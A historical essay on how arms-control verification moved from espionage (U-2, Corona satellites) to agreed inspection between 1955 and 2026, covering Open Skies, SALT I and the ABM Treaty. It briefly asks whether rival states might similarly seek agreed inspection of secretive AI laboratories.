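# From spying to agreed inspection in arms control, 1955 to 2026, and what it suggests about secretive AI laboratories

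## Spying, inspection and the problem both try to solve

Arms control is the limiting of weapons by agreement between states that may one day fight each other. It includes treaties that cap the number of missiles or warships each side may own, treaties that ban a class of weapon outright, and arrangements for checking that each side complies. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union learned about each other's weapons mostly by spying, and the Soviet government regarded foreign inspection as disguised spying. By 1992 Washington and Moscow had signed treaties that allowed each side to inspect the other's missile bases and fly aircraft over its territory, though both continued to spy.

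An arms race costs both sides money and may gain them nothing. If two rivals each add a hundred missiles, they end up about as strong relative to each other as before. They could save the money by agreeing not to build the missiles, but states rarely make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion and argue that the main obstacle to reducing such spending is the difficulty of checking compliance.

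Suppose two states each promise to stop at a hundred missiles. The first keeps its promise, but the second builds fifty more in a secret plant, and at the next crisis it has a lead that the first has no time to make up. If the first state had found the plant within a month or two, it could have restarted its own production, and the second would have gained very little by cheating. A state therefore needs checks that warn it early enough to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that American officials have used much the same standard, calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

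That standard lets small violations go undetected, and how small they have to be depends on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads with a limit of zero. Ten hidden warheads change little between two states that have a hundred each, but they could decide a war against a rival that has none. A total ban therefore needs much closer monitoring than a cap, even though it is the simpler rule.

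### Collecting evidence and judging it

Monitoring means collecting evidence about the other side's weapons, while verification means judging from all the available evidence whether the other side is keeping the agreement. People often call both "verification", which obscures much of what governments argue about.

A satellite photograph might show a new hall beside a missile factory. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Analysts then compare it with older pictures and other evidence, but they may still not know what the hall is for. Someone has to decide whether the treaty forbids the hall and, if so, whether the breach creates a risk worth confronting the other government about. The Congressional Research Service describes this last step as more political than technical, because the evidence will almost always have gaps and the treaty's wording may not settle the case. Two officials can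 therefore read the same photograph correctly and still disagree about compliance.

American procedure treats verification and monitoring as separate jobs. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies write their own assessment of monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

Monitoring comes in two forms. *Unilateral monitoring* needs no help from the state being observed. In the 1970s, for example, American satellites photographed Soviet missile silos from orbit. Arms treaties call a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors its *national technical means*. Spying is also unilateral monitoring, but the treaty term does not cover it. The Congressional Research Service points out that governments would collect this kind of intelligence with or without an agreement.

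*Cooperative monitoring* depends on the watched state's permission or help. It includes agreed overflights, exchanges of data and *on-site inspection*, which is a visit by another party's inspectors to a place where activity limited by an agreement might occur. From July 1988, for example, American inspectors continuously monitored what left a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, under a treaty that gave them the right to be there. The line between cooperative monitoring and monitoring without the watched state's help is not always sharp, because a treaty can also oblige a state not to interfere with the other side's satellites, which is itself a form of help.

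### The trade-off

Letting the other side look wherever it likes would make checking easier, but the access that shows compliance can also reveal secrets that would help the inspecting side in a war. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. For example, an inspector who has come to make sure that a base holds no banned missiles has to go round the base, and he may also learn where the guards stand, how thick the shelter walls are, and whether weapons that no treaty limits are in good order.

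American intelligence officers studied the problem long before any treaty gave Soviet inspectors access to American missile bases. In May 1951 they considered a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union would keep a continuing census of all their armed forces and weapons, including atomic weapons, and verify each other's figures as a first step towards limits. Their analysis became a top-secret CIA Special Estimate, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*. In a passage that Coe and Vaynman quote in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the analysts wrote that the more frequent and thorough the inspection, the less room there would be for Soviet concealment, but "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". They added that protecting American secrets and forcing out Soviet ones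 were largely contradictory aims.

The CIA proposed that inspectors establish only numbers, types and sizes, and that they move as freely as possible within those limits. The census would exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, because the agency regarded these as the measure of American technological superiority. The two countries would release their least sensitive figures first and take each step at the same time. The agency accepted that the United States would learn less under these rules.

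The analysts also considered which side would gain more from inspection, and their answer varied with the subject. Moscow already knew far more about the United States than Washington knew about the Soviet Union, so the United States would probably learn more from the first, shallow rounds of counting. They also expected it to gain more from the "collateral" information visitors would pick up, such as the condition of the economy or how well soldiers maintained their equipment, because the Soviet system was so closed. But Coe and Vaynman report that the agency expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because it had little intelligence of its own on the subject.

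The CIA thought its own scheme would be extremely difficult to carry out. It was also convinced that the Soviet Union would sign any such agreement in bad faith, so the estimate is better evidence of what American officials feared than of what Soviet inspectors would have done. But the trade-off exists even without bad faith, because an honest inspector takes home the same knowledge as a dishonest one, and his government may use it years later.

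According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet diplomats acknowledged in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations that inspectors needed access to military sites, but also that what they learned there might harm the host's security until disarmament was complete. The diplomats proposed disarming in stages, with inspection expanding as the weapons were eliminated. In the 1980s, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summarized the Soviet disagreement with the United States by saying that Washington considered a promise to disarm without adequate control an empty gesture, while Moscow considered an attempt to verify military activity without disarmament to be espionage.

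### Battleships and bare cupboards

States can escape the trade-off if they can see enough from outside. The best early example is from between the two world wars, when the great powers limited their large warships by treaty at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. The treaties set maximum sizes and gun calibres for these ships and capped each navy's total tonnage. Coe and Vaynman argue that no power needed inspectors to check these limits, because espionage and newspaper reports were good enough.

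Few weapons are harder to hide than a battleship. Shipyards typically built them in the open, where spies could see the work. Each ship took years to finish, so a rival that noticed late still had time to start building its own. In 1921 the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear "from one source or another" of any new battleship or submarine. A French delegate at Washington likewise said it was difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies could not catch a ship slightly over its permitted weight, but the Admiralty did not much mind, since it expected to notice any large excess.

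Coe and Vaynman call an agreement of this kind, which relies on unilateral monitoring alone, a *closed deal*. An *open deal* adds cooperative monitoring. Their claim that the naval treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring is slightly too strong, because the Washington treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and how large the ship would be. This was a modest exchange of data. But the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect, and the limits still restrained the building of big warships for more than a decade. The limits ended in the mid-1930s when, according to Coe and Vaynman, political change in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

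The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but made no progress. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly. Factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers, and an airliner might serve as a bomber in an emergency. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they saw no way to verify where the civilian industry stopped and the military one began.

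Inspection could have helped, and the powers knew it from their experience in defeated Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had placed German forces under close supervision by Allied officials, and both the British and the French believed that this had worked. France wanted inspection in any general agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused. The Admiralty's reason, given in a 1932 memorandum for the Cabinet, was that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard" the following year.

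The British also worried about what inspection would reveal to an ally. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and inspectors who reported empty depots would have shown the French that the guarantee was worth very little. The Americans feared that the Japanese would discover too much about the defences of the Philippines. These are internal papers, which makes them fairly strong evidence of motive, since ministers had little reason to invent an embarrassing weakness when writing to one another.

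A rival explanation is that the powers limited battleships because they were offensive weapons, and did not limit defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence of this in conference transcripts and in British and American internal discussions, and found little support. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each state tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive, and they never agreed on definitions. Visibility fits the outcome better, since the powers limited the weapons they could count from a distance and kept competing in the rest.

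### From 1955 to 2026

The Soviet–American story runs through the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1955 | President Eisenhower proposes that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Moscow refuses. |
| 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane in May. In August the United States recovers its first film from a spy satellite. |
| 1972 | The SALT I agreements limit missile launchers and missile defences. Each side checks by its own technical means. |
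| 1986 | The Soviet leadership overrides its General Staff and accepts inspection of military activities in Europe. |
| 1987 | The INF Treaty bans ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and gives each side the right to inspect the other's missile sites. |
| 1992 | The United States, Russia and other countries sign the Open Skies Treaty, which permits unarmed observation flights over their territory. |
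| 2019 to 2026 | The United States leaves the INF Treaty (2019) and Open Skies (2020). Russia leaves Open Skies (2021) and suspends its part in New START, the last treaty limiting both sides' long-range nuclear weapons (2023). New START expires in February 2026. |

Spying was enough to sustain the naval treaties. In 2011, even with inspectors at work in both countries under New START, the Congressional Research Service still described national technical means as the source of most of the information that verification required. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a popular reading of these dates, that spying failed and inspection replaced it. It also leaves unexplained why governments accepted inspectors whom they had refused for thirty years.

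A similar choice may now face governments that compete in artificial intelligence. An AI developer that can resist a capable foreign intelligence service protects its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a working model, from being copied by a thief. The same security hides much of what a rival government might otherwise learn about the developer's work. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder than warships to limit by spying alone, because they are not large objects that are easy to tell from civilian ones. Other software, including AI, has the same drawback. Would rival states that could no longer see into each other's AI laboratories turn to agreed inspection, as Washington and Moscow did?

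## Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal and the Soviet refusal

In the summer of 1955, American officials did not know with any confidence how many long-range bombers the Soviet Union had or where it kept them. The Soviet government barred foreigners from much of the country and published almost nothing about its forces. The United States would not have working spy satellites for another five years, and its high-altitude U-2 spy plane did not fly over Moscow until July 1956.

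Soviet officials had much less trouble learning about the United States. In Geneva on 20 July, President Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that the Russians already knew where American installations were because the United States had no Iron Curtain. His example was the Smyth report, the official account of the atomic bomb project, which included a map of the plutonium works at Hanford. He called it "a perfect bomber's map", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955).

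The hydrogen bomb made it dangerous for the United States to know so little about Soviet forces. A week after the summit, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the president's senior advisers that aerial inspection could prevent nuclear war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He argued that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of surviving the reply. To be certain, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's bombers on the ground, which required surprise. If each side could photograph the other's airfields at will, an attacker would struggle to prepare a large force unseen.

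At lunch on 20 July, Eisenhower admitted to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, who had worked with him in occupied Berlin, that photographs would not show the bombs themselves. If the United States wanted to hide five hundred atomic bombs, he said, no inspector could find them, and the Soviet Union could do the same. But neither country could hide its airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955) records him asking whether inspectors might at least watch those.

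### From Quantico to Geneva

The idea of overflights had reached Eisenhower through an exercise in political warfare. In June Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, sponsored a panel at Quantico, Virginia, to look for Soviet vulnerabilities before the summit with the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Walt Rostow, an economic historian, chaired the panel, whose many recommendations included "free overflights of aircraft" and mutual inspection of military installations.

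Officials who reviewed the panel's work were not much impressed. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, quoted the panel's aim of exacting from the enemy "genuine concessions without sacrifice of deterrent strength", and treated the result as a list of tactical moves without a strategy. Corso (1955), in the memorandum *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, thought unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the good ones.

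The idea survived because people with more influence took it up. Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, was studying inspection, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* credits him with most of the drafting. The State Department's historians trace the proposal to Quantico. Both accounts may be right, since the panel supplied the idea and someone still had to turn it into an offer. On 19 July, Rockefeller, Stassen, Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Arthur Radford and two colleagues sent Eisenhower a telegram from Paris recommending it.

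The next morning, Eisenhower tested the idea on Eden at breakfast. The group had been discussing a much narrower scheme for inspecting the opposing forces in Europe, one version of which would have exempted Soviet, American and British territory. Eisenhower said he would go further and accept mutual overflights of the United States and the Soviet Union, and that his country would lose nothing by them.

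At lunch Eisenhower asked Zhukov whether inspection of large installations would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov called it "entirely possible" but kept returning to the need to reduce forces. They were discussing inspection in general, so his answer was weak evidence that Moscow would accept American aircraft. Eisenhower did not trust the answer much either. According to his secretary's diary, quoted by the Office of the Historian, he said that Zhukov was no longer the man he had known and had been "well trained for this performance".

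At six that evening the president met Dulles and the party from Paris. According to Livingston Merchant, a diplomat who was there, nobody argued against the proposal. The group debated whether Eisenhower should include it in a general speech on disarmament or present it alone. They also agreed to give the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation no more than a few hints about it.

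Dulles (1955) drafted a top-secret cable the same day, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, asking Washington to tell two or three trusted congressional leaders. He insisted that no one suggest the move was "premeditated and prearranged".

### Two plans for inspection

On the afternoon of 21 July, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other". Each would then let the other photograph its territory from the air, take as many pictures as it chose and carry them home to study. Although Eisenhower did not spell this out, the blueprint would be a declaration that the other side could check against its photographs. For example, a country would have to explain an airfield that appeared in a photograph but not on its blueprint.

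The offer included no arms reductions. Eisenhower called it only a beginning and said that the United States would cut its forces as far as a proven inspection system could guarantee the results. He conceded that no one had found a way to verify that a state had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, had opened that afternoon's disarmament discussion by asking for a Western answer to his government's plan of 10 May. The plan would have limited American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and British and French forces to 650,000 each. The powers would give up nuclear weapons in stages, and until then would use them only in defence against aggression and by decision of the UN Security Council. International inspectors would staff control posts at large ports, railway junctions and airports.

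Each government had designed its inspection plan to detect the attack it feared most. Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that the control posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces, and Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. They had reason to be, because Germany had invaded in 1941, and Zhukov had told Eisenhower at lunch that the Soviet Union did not want a repetition of that year. An inspector at a railway junction would notice armoured divisions moving west but not a bomber taking off from a distant airfield. Aerial photographs would help monitor bombers. Eisenhower also thought the Soviet scheme needed too many inspectors to be practical.

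The two governments also disagreed about timing, since the Soviet plan tied inspection to agreed cuts and Eisenhower wanted inspection first. When he met Zhukov again on 23 July, Eisenhower remarked that both governments had admitted there was no sure way to inspect or control atomic stockpiles. He took this as a reason to study the problem before making any commitment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation at the President's Villa, Geneva* (1955). Soviet leaders still wanted a commitment to abolish the weapons.

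### The Soviet case

Khrushchev gave his answer at the buffet after the session. The American ambassador in Moscow, who took the notes, described the reaction as "100 percent negative" (Bohlen, 1955, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*). Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had, while armaments stayed as they were or even grew.

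Eisenhower replied by reminding Zhukov how many rubles he would have given during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev answered that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that the same knowledge would be reassuring in peacetime, but his example supports the Soviet argument at least as much as his own, because photographs of airfields taken in peacetime would help bomber crews if war came.

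The terms were formally equal, but the Soviet Union had more left to reveal. Eisenhower had told Eden that the United States would lose nothing because the Russians already knew so much about it. Dulles reported in his secret cable that American military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". Khrushchev had not seen these papers, but they support his suspicion that the plan was a good way of collecting intelligence.

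Secrecy also mattered more to the Soviet Union because it had the weaker nuclear force. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that on 4 August the Council discussed an advisory panel's view that Moscow would be more amenable while it was, and knew it was, the weaker power. Aerial photography would have removed two protections: an enemy who does not know where a small bomber force is based cannot be sure of destroying it, and an enemy who overestimates its size may be even more cautious.

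This argument uses Dulles's own reasoning to object to his plan. If only an attacker certain of escaping retaliation would start a nuclear war, accurate pictures of every Soviet airfield might have given the United States that certainty. The argument is an inference from Soviet interests, because Khrushchev did not make it at the buffet and was unlikely to admit weakness to an American president. But British ministers had refused inspection for a similar reason in the 1930s, when they did not want other countries to learn how low their stocks were.

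The area of inspection Eisenhower proposed also favoured the United States. It covered only the two countries' own territory, so Soviet flights would have missed American forces abroad, including those at bases near the Soviet frontiers. Zhukov had complained at lunch that NATO leaders spoke of annihilating the Soviet Union from such bases.

Finally, Soviet leaders believed they had already made a large concession and received no reply. Bulganin told the conference that Moscow had now accepted the Western powers' own figures for the limits on armies in the May plan. Eisenhower did not respond to the plan in his speech. When Zhukov pressed him two days later, Eisenhower said he had not had time to consult the other countries involved.

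### The offer grows and the refusal stands

Negotiation continued in letters and at the United Nations. An American government chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, gives the sequence. The United States presented an outline plan on 30 August. On 19 September Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that aerial photography would not lead to reductions, and that the plan ignored forces and bases outside the two countries. On 7 October the Americans offered to extend the plan to other countries. Eisenhower also agreed to accept the Soviet ground-control teams if Moscow combined them with aerial inspection.

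In principle, these changes met the complaint about overseas bases, though each ally would still have had to consent. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, over Soviet opposition, to urge priority for both Eisenhower's plan and Bulganin's ground posts. Bulganin again declined aerial inspection on 1 February 1956. The following month, according to ICAAD's copy of the chronology, the Americans proposed a trial in a 300-by-100-mile strip of each country, and the Soviets rejected that too.

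The wish to hide the Soviet bomber force cannot fully explain the last refusal, because so small a strip would have exposed very little of that force. Soviet leaders may have feared that a trial would lead to something larger. They also objected in principle to inspection before disarmament, and the American concessions did not address that objection. In 1960 Khrushchev was still insisting that disarmament had to come first, after which countries would be open and any kind of control would be possible, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Files*.

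Yet the cuts on offer had become less attractive to Moscow. In March 1956 the Americans proposed a first-phase level of 2.5 million men, well above the figures Bulganin had accepted.

The Soviet government did not oppose all inspection, but it would not accept inspection that came before disarmament and covered the whole country. The Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* describes an established Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections "in any form", which is hard to reconcile with the control posts in the May plan.

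### Whether Washington meant it

Dulles's cable supports the view that the offer was propaganda. He hoped that surprise would deprive Moscow of the advantage it drew from the slogan "ban the bomb", and he wanted a planned move to look spontaneous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article from the period, described the American purpose as bringing "maximum moral pressure on the Russians". But the article also noted that similar pressure had eventually persuaded Moscow to accept Eisenhower's scheme for an international atomic pool, so even a publicity campaign could be meant to produce agreement. If the offer was only propaganda, Washington wanted a refusal, and better terms would not have produced a treaty.

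Officials' private discussions make it difficult to dismiss Open Skies as propaganda. At the National Security Council on 28 July, Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the speech "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and hold off criticism for at least a month. Stassen's staff were already working out the details, and Eisenhower was ready to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals. When Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs during their inspection flights, Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few planes.

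Khrushchev's own view is uncertain. According to Bohlen's notes, he was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere, but Eisenhower told the council a week later that Khrushchev had called the plan primarily a propaganda move. Bohlen's account of the buffet is probably more reliable, since he was taking notes. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev complained the next day about people who make proposals knowing that others will turn them down. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

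A later study, *Open Skies*, describes the offer partly as a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. On this reading, the talks failed because the Soviet Union failed the test. Washington would have learned a good deal if Moscow had accepted, but the refusal was poor evidence of hostile intentions. A Soviet government planning a surprise attack would have refused the flights, but so would one that planned no attack and wanted to hide how few bombers it had.

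Eisenhower had another way of getting the photographs. He had approved the U-2 programme in November 1954, eight months before the speech, so the Soviet refusal cannot have prompted it. He still had a genuine reason to seek Soviet permission, because governments normally treated an unauthorized flight through their airspace as an act of war. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Eisenhower said that such flights were necessary in the absence of an open skies agreement. The refusal had by then become a useful justification. Nothing in Dulles's cable or the council's minutes suggests that anyone planned this in 1955, though that is weak evidence because the aircraft was so secret.

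Washington would most likely have honoured a Soviet acceptance, because it expected to gain more than Moscow from the flights. That imbalance also gave Moscow good reason to refuse. A better bargain would probably have required the United States to offer early cuts in its own forces in return for access, but Eisenhower had less need to make that concession because the U-2 spy plane was almost ready to fly.

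## How spying from above came to verify treaties, and where it fell short

A U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, less than a year after Moscow had refused Eisenhower's offer of agreed flights. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty promising not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Neither had let an inspector into its missile bases in those years, so verifying the treaty depended on the kind of photography that Khrushchev had dismissed in 1955 as a service to the intelligence agencies.

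### The missing bombers

Eisenhower sent the U-2 mainly to find out about Soviet bombers and missiles. At an air show in 1955, observers had reported more than thirty of the new Bison heavy bombers. They had seen the same ten aircraft several times, because the formation circled out of sight and came back, according to the CIA's secret history of the U-2 programme (CIA, 1992). Early in 1956 the Air Force chief of staff told senators that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s.

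Eisenhower approved ten days of flights, and CIA pilots flew five missions over the Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July. The first photographed the Leningrad shipyards, where the Soviet navy built many of its submarines, and several airfields that might hold Bison bombers. The next day's flight passed over Moscow and photographed the Bison's factory and test airfield, a missile plant and a rocket-engine plant. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was alarmed to hear that the first two flights had covered Leningrad and Moscow. Richard Bissell, who ran the programme, told him that the first time was the safest.

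The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost a hundred Bison bombers. By the end of August, the CIA's photo interpreters had examined nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s, so the photographs restrained one side's arms programme without any agreement.

But the administration could not show anyone the photographs. Even many of the CIA's own analysts lacked clearance to see them. When the CIA lowered its Bison figures that November without naming its source, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to hold down military spending. Secret evidence was enough for a president to decide how many bombers to buy, but it would be harder to use to accuse a treaty partner of cheating, since Congress and the allies would want to see the proof.

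The flights were also less secret than Eisenhower had expected. The CIA had assured him that Soviet radar would probably miss most of them, but it detected the first ones. Photo interpreters later found MiG fighters on the film, climbing towards the U-2 and falling away. On 10 July Moscow sent a protest that described the routes of the first two flights, and Eisenhower stopped the programme that evening. Washington replied that no American "military planes" had been there, which was true only because the aircraft belonged to the CIA. Eisenhower told Dulles that he had "lost enthusiasm" and that the American reaction to similar Soviet flights "would be drastic". He changed his mind after the crises in Poland and Hungary that autumn, but used the aircraft sparingly.

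### From aircraft to satellites

By 1960 American officials worried more about missiles than bombers. Khrushchev claimed that his factories were producing intercontinental missiles in series, and American analysts could neither confirm this nor rule it out. One of that year's estimates, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, reports that an exhaustive review had failed to establish a production rate or identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. The analysts still believed that series production had begun, because the time since the first tests, the success of those tests and their growing frequency made Khrushchev's claim seem more credible.

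On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. American officials said that a weather aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev waited two days before revealing that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the film. According to the CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960), he said he had kept quiet "to see what the Americans would invent". The Paris summit collapsed two weeks later when Eisenhower would not condemn the flights. The Office of the Historian writes that Eisenhower planned to continue them, but according to the Almanac's day-by-day account, he told the other leaders in Paris that he had suspended the flights and would not resume them.

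The Soviet government also pressured the countries that had lent their airfields. Powers had taken off from Pakistan and was heading for Norway. Khrushchev threatened to strike such bases, and the Soviet defence minister announced that he had ordered rocket attacks on any base from which an intruding aircraft took off. By the end of May, Norway's foreign minister had said that allied reconnaissance aircraft would get no more permits without his government's special approval.

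The United States had a replacement within months: Corona, a secret satellite programme that flew under the cover name Discoverer. Each satellite photographed the ground on film and dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it parachuted down. According to Aviation Week's *CIA Reveals Details*, the first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than 24 U-2 flights had in four years. The early pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but missile bases were large enough to see in them.

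In September 1961, American intelligence agencies told their superiors that they had made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet missile strength. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) puts that strength at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire missiles at the United States. The declassified text omits most references to the sources, but it dates the improvement in coverage to mid-1960, which fits the timing of the Corona spy satellite programme. The analysts also cite a clandestine source on Soviet plans for a less bulky missile, so photographs were not their only evidence.

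The analysts had learned what to look for by studying the Soviet test range at Tyuratam, where one launch area had a pair of pads served by road. They found the same layout at three sites under construction elsewhere, and at one of them, Yur'ya, they counted eight launchers in four pairs. They had good coverage of just over half the territory where such sites were most likely, and the upper end of their estimate allowed for bases they had missed. They judged that even a simple complex took about two years to build. They also thought they would detect the large construction programme the Soviet Union would need to add a hundred or more launchers a year, which was the kind of early warning an arms agreement would require.

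Even with better photographs, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He put the number of launchers at about 50 in mid-1961 and expected 250 by mid-1963, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force. The new evidence also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

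Soviet leaders did not want satellites overhead any more than they had wanted aircraft. American agencies had "no doubt" of this in August 1960, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their estimate, but they expected Moscow to have only a "marginal capability" to interfere with the satellites for some time. They thought the Soviet Union might start a protest campaign if American publicity about the satellites threatened its prestige. The missile that hit Powers could not reach a satellite, and a satellite had no pilot to put on trial and did not need an ally's airfield.

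The legal position was also different, because states had sovereignty over the air above them but no treaty extended it into orbit. The Soviet Union had itself sent Sputnik over other countries in 1957 without asking permission. Soviet diplomats argued at the United Nations in 1962 that spying from space was unlawful, but they dropped the argument the following year, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. It had at first put up with American satellites because it could not stop them, but a ban would now have hurt it too.

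### Counting launchers instead of missiles

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Coe and Vaynman recount that the plan called for extensive on-site inspection and that the Soviet Union rejected it.

Although the United States was asking for inspections, it did not much want them either. A senior official told the journalist John Newhouse that inspecting each other's inventories was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". In government papers from 1964, officials warned that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, might learn how American warheads worked and how they would get past Soviet defences. They concluded that inspecting the factories that made these vehicles was against American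 interests, but also that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more observation.

The two sides agreed to a freeze in May 1972. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons and a separate treaty on missile defences. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning the silos on land and the tubes in submarines from which missiles could be fired, but not the number of missiles either side could own. It provided for no inspectors.

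Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to satellites, which they say arrived between the two negotiations. Their chronology is wrong, since Corona had been returning film for more than three years when Washington proposed the 1964 freeze. But satellites may still explain the outcome if their coverage, and American confidence in it, improved between the negotiations. Coe and Vaynman's stronger evidence is the change in what the two sides limited. A country can build and store missiles indoors, but a silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig and can't be moved. The negotiators limited launchers, the part of the force that satellites could count.

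American analysts had another reason to prefer launchers. Before the missile talks, they had begun to rank launchers above missiles in their estimates because the number of launchers was "militarily more important", according to an internal history by the CIA (1975). A missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a war, but it is still of some use later. The 1961 estimate had assumed that Soviet bases probably kept spare missiles and could fire a second round after some hours, and a limit on launchers did not restrict the number of spares.

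The choice also left out warheads. Both countries were learning to fit several warheads to one missile, each aimed at a different target, and satellite photographs of a closed silo could not show how many the missile inside carried. Each side could therefore add many warheads in the 1970s without digging new silos.

Another explanation for the two outcomes is that the Soviet Union had caught up by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. The 1972 freeze left it with about 1,600 land-based intercontinental launchers, while the United States had 1,054. This probably explains more of the Soviet change of mind than satellites do, since Soviet leaders had no reason to make an inferior position permanent. It does not explain why the United States dropped its demand for inspectors or why the agreement counted silos, both of which satellites explain better.

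### Agreed protection for spying

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. Its Article XII, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, set out how each side would check on the other. The Interim Agreement used nearly the same words.

The article began by requiring each side to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" in accordance with international law. The treaty did not define these means or mention satellites, but the reference to international law narrowed them considerably. It allowed a camera in orbit or a radar on a country's own soil, but not a U-2 over Sverdlovsk or an agent inside a missile factory.

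The second paragraph forbade each side to interfere with technical means that met this condition. For example, a government could not shoot down the other's satellite or blind its camera. It could still arrest spies and shoot at intruding aircraft, because the treaty did not protect them.

Under the third paragraph, neither side could use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Without this rule, a government could have left the satellites alone and hidden its launchers under camouflage. The rule did not require changes to current construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof. The two sides could still disagree about whether a cover was meant to conceal something. In the 1970s, Soviet officials complained that American crews were covering Minuteman missile silos with large shelters during building work. The Americans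 answered that the shelters kept out the weather, and later made them smaller.

The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them. The arrangement lay between espionage and inspection. Each side still collected its own evidence, decided where to point its cameras and kept the pictures, but it now relied on the other side's promise not to block their view. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a closed deal, though it involved a little cooperation.

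Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials privately discussed complaints such as the one about the shelters. The commission could discuss ambiguous activities and accidental interference with satellites, and agree on how to dismantle banned weapons. Each government decided what information to provide. The commission could not punish a violation, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. It mainly let one side ask about something in a photograph before treating it as a breach.

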